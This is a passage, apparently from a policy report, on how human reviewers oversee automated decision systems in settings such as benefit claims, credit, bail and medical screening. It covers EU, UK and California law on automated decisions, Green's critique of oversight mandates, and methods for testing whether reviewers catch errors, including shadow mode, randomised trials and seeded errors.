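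Feedback and training on errors are the better-tested remedies, though neither experiment lasted long enough to show their effects on reviewers over years. They also take fewer resources than unaided practice, because an office that re-examines overrides already has most of the material. Unaided practice is still necessary where staff must be able to work during a software failure, since feedback on reviews does not teach anyone to decide a claim without the software.

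### A reviewer's job specification

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, domain experts tried out oversight work, and one of their main requests was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. A written job specification can provide this, and it also commits the employer to those terms. The law may require some of its contents. The figures below are examples for the benefit office, which should replace them with its own measurements.

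| Item | What the office commits to in writing |
|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer has decided this type of claim without the software for at least a year. She passes a yearly test that includes the software's known errors. |
| Information | She sees the original documents, the current rules and a list of known faults. Each month she learns which of her overrides and acceptances were right. |
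| Minutes per case | She has ten minutes on average, with no limit on a single file, and 15% of her hours stay free. If the queue grows, her manager removes claims and does not shorten reviews. |
| Power to stop the system | If she finds the same fault in three claims, she can pause automatic decisions on that type of claim. A named manager must confirm or lift the pause within one working day. |
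| Route for escalation | She can ask a colleague for a second opinion, a named specialist about the rules, and the provider about faults. The specialist and the provider answer in writing within five days. |
| Protection | She faces no penalty for an override that rested on a document or a recorded reason, even if it proves wrong. Someone outside her line of management hears disputes. |

The power to stop the system depends on having somewhere else to send the work. If a pause sends 40 claims a day to people, and each takes 30 minutes, the office needs 20 extra hours of work a day, but its two reviewers have only about 12 between them. Unless the office can borrow staff or accept delayed payments, a reviewer will hesitate to stop the system because she knows the office can't handle the claims.

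Escalation also depends on people having time to consult each other. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop their expertise partly by consulting colleagues, and that an AI's apparent certainty may discourage them from asking. Banks does not measure this effect, but a second opinion is a precaution that takes little time if the office reserves it for doubtful claims. The colleague should form her view before she hears the first reviewer's, because otherwise she may just confirm it.

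Reviewers need protection because even good ones often make wrong overrides. In the office's low-confidence claims, about one override in five is wrong, although the reviews prevent far more errors than they add. A manager who reprimanded someone for every wrong override would issue about 50 reprimands a month, and would soon see fewer correct overrides as well as fewer wrong ones. The manager should instead ask whether the reviewer had a sensible reason given what she knew, and ask the same about a sample of the outputs she accepted. If one fault gets past several reviewers, the EDPS advises looking for the cause in the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the person who signed.

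## Meeting legal requirements for human oversight

An employer that promises in writing that its reviewers will have competence, authority and support has already done part of what European law will require. Some laws restrict decisions made without human involvement, and others require the suppliers and users of risky systems to make human oversight possible. A benefit office in an EU country is already subject to the first kind of law and has until December 2027 to prepare for the second.

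### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so an office can break the rule even if no claimant objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

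The benefit office's software decides 8,000 claims a month that no caseworker sees. The office can realistically justify those decisions only under a law that authorises them, because a benefit is not a contract and a claimant who needs rent money is hardly free to refuse consent. According to the CJEU, such a law must give people at least the right to have a person intervene, to state their point of view and to challenge the decision. It must also include measures against errors and discrimination. Without such a law, sending only the doubtful claims to caseworkers would be unlawful, even though it leaves fewer wrong decisions than having them review every claim.

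*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

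The CJEU disagreed with that last point. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" covers the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank generally would not have the information.

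Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the outcome depended heavily on the finding about banks. If banks often lent to people with poor scores, the same calculation might not count as a decision. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

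The judgment's implications for the 2,000 claims that caseworkers do review are less clear. The benefit office runs the software and makes the decision, so it could explain both, and the Court's worry about a gap between two organisations does not arise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) nevertheless reads the judgment broadly, arguing that a decision can be automated under Article 22 if it rests decisively on an automated result, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. That is a plausible reading of "determining role", but the Court was not ruling on such a case.

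An office that wants to be safe under the broad reading has to show that its caseworkers do not simply follow the software. A high rate of agreement proves little either way, so the best evidence is how caseworkers respond when the software proposes a refusal that the applicant's payslip contradicts.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats oversight as a matter of product design and staffing. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, though an office that uses such software may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

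Article 14 is addressed to the provider. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Together, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

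- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

What counts as a safe state depends on the system. A factory robot can safely stop moving, but if the benefit software stops, families may go unpaid. A safe stop for the software would probably keep existing payments going and pass new claims to caseworkers.

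The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would accept 40% of false matches and their judgements are independent, both would accept only 16%. But two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, and a second person who knows the first one's answer may add little. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

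Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Polish job centres where managers forbade overrides would have struggled to meet this standard. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also lists duties to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform others if it poses a risk. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and public authorities must comply with registration duties.

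None of these duties on high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Transitional rules may give systems already in use more time. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so the office cannot wait until December 2027 to find a legal basis for its 8,000 unreviewed decisions.

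### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

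Britain's new rules are more permissive than the EU's. An organisation can generally automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a British office could more easily automate decisions about housing benefit than about disability benefit. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate for human involvement to count as "meaningful", although ministers can issue regulations on what qualifies.

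California's privacy regulator has set a more specific test for human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who approves a score without opening the application would fail the second requirement, however senior she is. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The regulations cover larger businesses but not public benefit offices.

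Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's discrimination law to automated decisions about employees and applicants. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years. A separate 2026 law concerns firing decisions made by AI alone. Unless its text sets another date, it should take effect on 1 January 2027, because California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass.

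### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption. Green examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk assessment tools used in American courts and child protection. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

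Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies call for. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade by having someone sign off on them. Officials with discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, override recommendations to release defendants, and are harsher toward Black defendants when they do. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that most officials can already disagree, that explanations have not helped people find errors, and that automation bias persists after training. London police officers assigned to check a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

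The second objection is that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by altering some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not.

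Oversight also provides someone to blame for a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lies mainly with the people who chose to use such a system.

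He also criticises guidance from European and British regulators under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) rightly require oversight to be more than a token gesture, but judging this by the override rate can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the benefit office told caseworkers to override 10% of the improved software's outputs to show their independence. Only 200 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, so at least 800 of the 1,000 overrides would replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

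### Justification and public approval

Green proposes that before an agency can use an algorithm, it must justify its plan in writing and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight.

The agency must explain in the written justification why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For the rest, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Trustworthiness here means accuracy and fairness in rigorous tests, and openness about the code and training data.

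| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | People decide, mainly or alone; algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, mainly or alone; algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefit office, checking a wage against an income limit would belong on the left side, and judging whether a family is in exceptional hardship would belong on the right. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency would keep monitoring the arrangement after launch.

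One proposed model for approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and obtain the city council's consent before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead invite public comments and explain how they responded.

The first stage directly addresses the problem that organisations rarely know whether their reviewers help. The second is harder to assess. A council can decide whether residents want a system, but its vote doesn't show that caseworkers catch errors, and Green acknowledges that broad public participation remains an unsolved problem. Delay also does harm if the existing process is worse. If unaided caseworkers make 1,000 errors a month and the software would make 500, six months of deliberation would lead to 3,000 additional errors. Those errors may be worth accepting if the review is likely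 to uncover a serious flaw or injustice, but an approval procedure should take them into account.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that organisations can design oversight to meet stated conditions, such as those of Sterz and colleagues, who require reviewers to have causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Many failures of oversight involve reviewers who lacked one of these, so they do not show that all reviewers must fail. Green mentions the Allegheny County hotline, where workers overrode many of the tool's errors, and accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat. He remains sceptical, for much the same reason as Bainbridge, because agencies usually adopt algorithms that predict better than the staff who have to check them. This objection is weaker where reviewers have information the algorithm never received.

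Another reply is that oversight protects people's ability to contest a decision. Appeals may produce better overrides than routine checks of the same files because claimants can tell a caseworker, for example, that a payslip covers two months. Green objects that relying on appeals places the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know their rights. If 30% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, 70% of the wrongful refusals will stand even if every appeal succeeds. The right to contest helps those who use it, but it cannot replace efforts to find unreported errors.

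Defenders can also point out that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act requires it particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. Green's criticism is therefore more convincing against rules that allow a system because a person is present, like the Wisconsin judgment, than against the AI Act. A deployer could still use a reviewer as an excuse for weaker testing. Article 27 of the Act will require public authorities to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. This requirement resembles Green's written justification, but a description is much weaker than the experimental evidence he wants.

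Good reviewers are not enough to justify every use of an algorithm. Green argues that if a system's purpose is unjust, a reviewer who improves its accuracy only makes the system harder to oppose.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act's provision on automation bias may be the hardest to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that a paragraph in the provider's manual is not enough to make reviewers aware of the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning alone may not achieve that, as it did not in Skitka's flight simulator study.

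Suppose a regulator suspects that automation bias led a caseworker to accept a wrongful refusal. Her awareness of the bias is a state of mind, and one mistake is weak evidence of it, since even a careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. To establish bias, the regulator would usually need many decisions or an experiment that recreated her working conditions, which would probably cost too much after the event.

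The regulator would also need to know what the right decision was. That is often possible for a benefit claim but harder when the dispute is about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds, so missing the provider's target is not enough to show whether the reviewer should have intervened.

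They conclude that, for now, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses who examine reviewers' working conditions. An expert might compare the time stamps on decisions with the time the files require. If reviewers approve each file in 86 seconds when checking it takes ten minutes, their signed statements that they know about automation bias are weak evidence of effective oversight.

The wording also places the duty on the provider, which has less control over the causes than the deployer. The provider designs the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides the workload, the training and the consequences of disagreeing with the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent and supported people should therefore include making them aware of automation bias. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet. Laux and Ruschemeier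 also warn that a law that names only automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that reviewers reject too readily. The additional false overrides would then harm deployers and claimants.

As a remedy, they propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research, which would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement might work best, but they doubt that lawmakers would require the expense for every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice between checklists, which are simple but may pass ineffective oversight, and experiments, which are more informative but expensive.

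### Evidence that oversight works in practice

An office can comply with some of these rules by having a procedure, a button or a trained member of staff, but none of these shows that reviewers correct errors. The middle column of the table below lists what the rules require. The evidence in the right-hand column is inferred from research on human oversight and is not legally required.

| Legal demand | What the rule requires | Evidence that it works in practice (inferred, not legally required) |
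|---|---|---|
| Decisions are not solely automated (GDPR Article 22, UK Article 22A) | Human involvement, or an applicable exception; the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance | Tested catch rate on outputs known to be wrong; a record of which documents reviewers opened |
| People can contest an automated decision (GDPR Article 22) | A way to obtain human intervention, state a view and challenge the decision | Share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal; days until a reply; share of appeals that succeed |
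| Reviewers can understand and interpret the system (AI Act, Article 14) | Design and information from the provider that make this possible | Reviewers' scores on sample outputs that include the system's known faults |
| Reviewers can remain aware of automation bias (AI Act, Article 14) | Measures from the provider that enable awareness | Accuracy on the same difficult claims with and without a wrong recommendation |
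| Reviewers can override or stop the system (AI Act, Article 14) | Working means to do both | Override logs that record which overrides were right; a timed drill that shows where claims go after a stop |
| Two people verify a remote biometric match (AI Act, Article 14) | Separate confirmation by two competent people, unless an exemption applies | Time stamps showing that the second person answered before seeing the first answer |
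| Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support (AI Act, Article 26) | Assignment of oversight to people who have them | Minutes per case compared with the time measured without a queue; a count of overrides that managers blocked |
| The deployer monitors the system and responds to risks (AI Act, Article 26) | Monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and suspension where necessary | Time from the first sign of a fault to the pause in decisions |
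| A person is involved in the decision (California privacy regulations) | Knowledge of how to use the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority to change the decision | A note in each file of the information that reviewers used besides the output |

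## Testing people and system together before launch

To find out whether caseworkers correct an automated system's errors, a benefit office has to test them on outputs whose right answers it already knows, before claimants' payments depend on the result. Hiring trained staff and giving them a well-designed screen and a stop button does not show whether they catch mistakes. The office can use five tests, each of which can reveal faults that the cheaper ones before it miss.

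### From past files to a randomised comparison

The cheapest test is to run the software on claims the office has already closed. This measures accuracy on the office's own claimants and documents, which may differ from the provider's, and shows whether the confidence scores are calibrated for each type of claim. The office has to restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, because a letter that arrived a month later, for example, would make the software look more accurate than it will be in use.

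In shadow mode, the software processes incoming claims, but its outputs do not affect the caseworkers' decisions. The office learns how many scans the software cannot read, how often it is unavailable, and how many claims a threshold would send to caseworkers. It can also compare the software's decisions with the caseworkers', but either may be wrong when they disagree. Suppose the software is right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions and unaided caseworkers on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 14% of claims, and the software will be right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. Counting every disagreement as a software error would therefore make its error rate seem almost three times as high as it is.

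To get better reference answers, two experienced caseworkers can independently decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's output, and a specialist can settle their disagreements. If each caseworker spends 30 minutes on a claim, this takes at least an hour of staff time per claim. Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time will still both be wrong on about 1% of claims. That matters little if the software errs on 17% of those claims, but a lot if it errs on 2%.

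The next test is a simulation in which caseworkers review copies of closed claims on the screen they will later use, with a realistic queue and the planned number of minutes per file. It gives the office its first estimates of their catch rate (c) and false override rate (f) without putting any claimant at risk. But people who know they are in a test may be unusually careful, and a simulation of a few days cannot show what habits they will form over several months.

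In a limited pilot, staff and the new system together decide a small share of real claims, ideally with someone checking the decisions before letters go out. The pilot can reveal problems that don't appear on screen, such as employers who don't answer the telephone or claimants who don't understand the letters. A pilot without serious errors does not prove that they are very rare. If an event does not occur in n cases, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After 500 claims without a serious error, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or 60 claims a month in the full service.

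The most demanding test compares caseworkers alone, the software alone, and both together. If the test omits the software alone, reviewers who make the software's decisions worse can still look useful, as the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. The office can assign claims at random to caseworkers with or without the software. To test the software alone, it can record what the software would have decided on every claim and check those decisions against the reference answers, so it needs no third group of claimants.

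If caseworkers alone get 10% of claims wrong and caseworkers using the software get 3.5% wrong, about 230 claims in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 5% and 3.5% would take about 2,800 claims in each of two separate groups. However, the office can compare the software alone with caseworkers using it on the same claims. The results differ only where a caseworker overrode the software, so the office can concentrate its checking on those claims.

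If claims are randomly assigned to be decided with or without the software, a caseworker who handles both kinds may apply what she learns from the software to the claims she decides alone, which makes the two groups more alike. A large agency can avoid this by randomising whole offices, but claims from the same office resemble each other, so each adds less information. With m claims per office and a correlation of ρ between claims from the same office, the effective sample size is the total number of claims divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 offices contribute 100 claims each and ρ is 0.02, the 2,000 claims provide only about as much information as 670 independent ones.

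### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Conditions where a system is used can make it perform worse than it did in testing, even if reviewers make no mistakes. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, and Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist for review, which could take up to ten weeks. Google had built software that identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses used the software in 11 clinics.

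The software's developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes lost time retaking or editing a rejected image. An accuracy figure based only on accepted images leaves out the rejected ones. If software is right on 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21%, it gives a right answer for only 75% of all images.

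The clinics also had to upload the images to Google's software over the internet, and several had slow connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses found this frustrating when they saw no sign of disease themselves. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the possible hardship. This could bias the test toward patients who find travel easy.

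The researchers responded by having eye specialists review unusable images together with the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner.

None of this means the software was inaccurate. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, found that such a system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. But 31.5% of the patients received a referral, for eye disease, poor vision or an unusable image. A clinic that used only the accuracy figure to plan its specialist appointments could have too few.

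Image quality has also been a problem outside Thailand. The Hospitalist reported on a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. The eye clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures at the primary care sites. Shadow mode would detect this problem if the usual staff took the photographs in the usual rooms. It would not have revealed the missed work or the nurses' advice to patients, because nobody acts on the output in shadow mode.

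### An AI stethoscope in general practice

Staff may also stop using a system. The TRICORDER trial, led by Imperial College London and published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, tested a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical activity and checks them for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to continue as usual. Together, the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients.

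Providing the stethoscope did not increase overall detection of heart failure, one of the main effects to be tested according to the trial's registration, *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. Practices with the device diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This was an intention-to-treat analysis, so it counted every practice in its assigned group, whether or not anyone there used the device. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the trial also found no significant increase for the other two conditions.

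The results looked very different among patients whom doctors examined with the device. Compared with similar patients in the other practices, they were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. The researchers had presented this comparison at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported a success. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the trial had finished by then, so only the analysis changed between the two announcements.

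The second comparison is weaker evidence because nobody randomised which patients were examined. Doctors used the stethoscope on people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, whom they might have sent for tests anyway. The researchers tried to match these patients with similar ones in the other practices, but those patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, not an examination with an ordinary stethoscope. The researchers also had enough linked records for only about half of the examined patients. Matching can allow for recorded differences such as age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion that a patient has a heart problem.

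A rough calculation suggests that selection explains at least part of the difference. Doctors used the device to examine 12,725 patients, under 2% of those registered at the 96 practices, but these patients had symptoms and would have accounted for a larger share of heart failure diagnoses. If that share was 5%, a true 2.33-fold increase in their diagnoses would have raised the total by almost 7%, well above the 2% upper limit of the main result's interval. A true 1.28-fold increase would have raised the total by 1.4%, which is compatible with both results.

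An increase in diagnoses also doesn't show that the diagnoses are better. In a comment on Lumley's post, Florian Klinglmueller observed that diagnosing everyone who rolls a six would also increase the number of diagnoses. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure were found not to have it after a blood test or scan.

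After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped altogether and that a single practice made almost a fifth of all recordings. If these figures are right, a few enthusiastic practices supplied a disproportionate share of the examined patients, which is another reason to doubt that the second comparison applies to general practice as a whole. Doctors mostly blamed the extra work of entering results by hand, because the device did not connect to their electronic records.

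The main result therefore estimates what a health service could expect from buying the stethoscope for practices like these, with low use counted as part of the outcome. It doesn't show that the stethoscope cannot detect heart disease. The result among examined patients is a reason to connect the device to the records and run another randomised trial. A four-week pilot might have missed the decline in use.

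Hinze describes another study, of 357 patients, in which an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of significant valve disease and an ordinary one detected 46.2%. Trained study coordinators operated the AI device, so the study could not show whether busy doctors would use it well. Only 13 patients had audible valve disease, of whom the AI device detected 12 and the ordinary stethoscope 6, so one more miss would have lowered the AI device's detection rate by almost eight points.

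### When a decision hides its own outcome

Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check the system's prediction. If a judge requires cash bail and the defendant stays in jail because they cannot pay it, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues addressed this problem in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Software calculated a pretrial risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and the researchers randomised whether the judge received them. The judge decided every case, so the trial did not randomise who had to pay bail, which would have been hard to justify.

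The researchers count two kinds of mistake. The first is releasing someone without cash bail who then fails to appear or commits a new offence. The second is requiring bail from someone who would have appeared and committed no new offence without it. The court can directly count only the first kind, because it never sees what people required to post bail would have done otherwise. Randomisation still makes it possible to calculate how much the score changes the number of mistakes of the second kind, as the following invented figures illustrate.

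| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then misconduct | 140 | 115 |
| Released without bail, no misconduct | 560 | 545 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 340 |

Let T be the number of defendants per 1,000 who would cause no trouble if released without bail. Because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random, T is the same in both columns, apart from random variation. The judge without the score required bail from T − 560 of these people, and the judge with the score from T − 545. Whatever T is, the score therefore led to 15 more unnecessary bail decisions and 25 fewer releases that ended in misconduct, a net reduction of 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases. The total number of mistakes remains unknown, but the office running the trial needs only the difference.

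The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It also assumes that a score in one case does not influence decisions in others. If judges learned from the scores and applied what they learned to cases without them, the second assumption would fail, and the difference between the two groups would understate the score's effect.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. When the algorithm would release someone from whom the judge required bail, the researchers cannot observe what would have happened under the algorithm's decision. They can calculate only a range for such cases, from the best possible result to the worst.

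In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions, and that following the algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to judges. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. These findings can both be true because Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted unnecessary bail and evaluated the recommendations at whatever release rate they produced. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. The places and algorithms also differed, so neither result is enough to predict how a score will affect decisions in another court.

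The benefit office can check entitlement directly, but outcomes would again be missing if it used software to predict which claimants will repay an emergency loan. In that case, the office could randomise whether caseworkers see the prediction and compare the two groups in the same way.

### How many errors a test needs

The catch rate depends only on cases in which the system is wrong, so a test can include thousands of files and still say little about it. To estimate a rate of about p to within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, the office needs roughly

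n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points requires a sample of about 92 system errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the office would have to examine about 4,600 ordinary cases to find that many, which would take 4,600 hours at an hour per reference answer. A margin of five points would require four times as many cases. The older software is wrong on 17% of its low-confidence claims, so about 540 of those claims would contain 92 errors.

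The errors also have to be different. If two caseworkers review the same 46 errors, the office gets 92 results, but an unusually easy error counts twice. The office also cannot tell from one caseworker's results how well her colleagues would do.

The false override rate, f, takes less work to measure, because correct outputs are plentiful and only the overrides need a reference answer. In the 2,000 low-confidence claims, caseworkers make about 254 overrides. If re-examination shows that 50 of them were wrong, and shadow mode has shown that about 1,660 of the outputs were right, f is about 3%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points.

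### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the office places among ordinary cases. Since the office knows the right answer, it can collect 92 errors without searching thousands of files. The measured catch rate is useful only if reviewers treat these errors as they would the software's own.

The best source of seeded errors is the software's own mistakes from past files and shadow mode, in the proportions in which they occurred. An invented error, such as a monthly income of €90,000, may be much easier to spot than a real one, such as a payslip that covers two months. The file must also contain the evidence a caseworker would normally have, and nothing that gives the error away, such as an old date or an unusual claim number. The office can check realism by comparing the catch rate on seeded errors with the rate on natural errors in a smaller sample. If caseworkers catch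 80% of seeded errors and 50% of natural ones, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the error rate in the test matters. Adding 92 seeded errors to 2,000 low-confidence claims raises the rate from 17% to about 21%, which probably makes little difference. If caseworkers instead reviewed every output of the improved software, adding 92 errors to 2,000 files would raise the rate from 2% to more than 6%, and the test would probably overstate the share of errors they catch. Spreading the 92 errors over 9,200 files would keep the rate at about 3%, but the test would take almost a month.

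Caseworkers who know that today's files contain planted errors will search harder than usual, so the test measures what they can do at their best. If the office tells them nothing, it may get a more realistic result but lose their trust when they find out, and employment or data protection law may forbid secret monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to announce that planted errors will appear over several weeks, without saying when or in which files. The office can then compare the first week with the last to see whether the extra vigilance fades. It should also promise not to use the results to rank individuals, because a caseworker who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

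Seeded errors cannot harm claimants in a simulation, because the files are copies. During a pilot, the office should also plant errors only in copies of closed claims and never change the recommendation on a live claim. The software that sends letters and payments must block these copies whatever the caseworker decides, and someone should check each day that the number blocked equals the number planted. Caseworkers also need a test telephone line for these claims, so that they don't call a real employer about a closed case. The office must keep the planted outputs out of the data the provider uses to train or evaluate the software.

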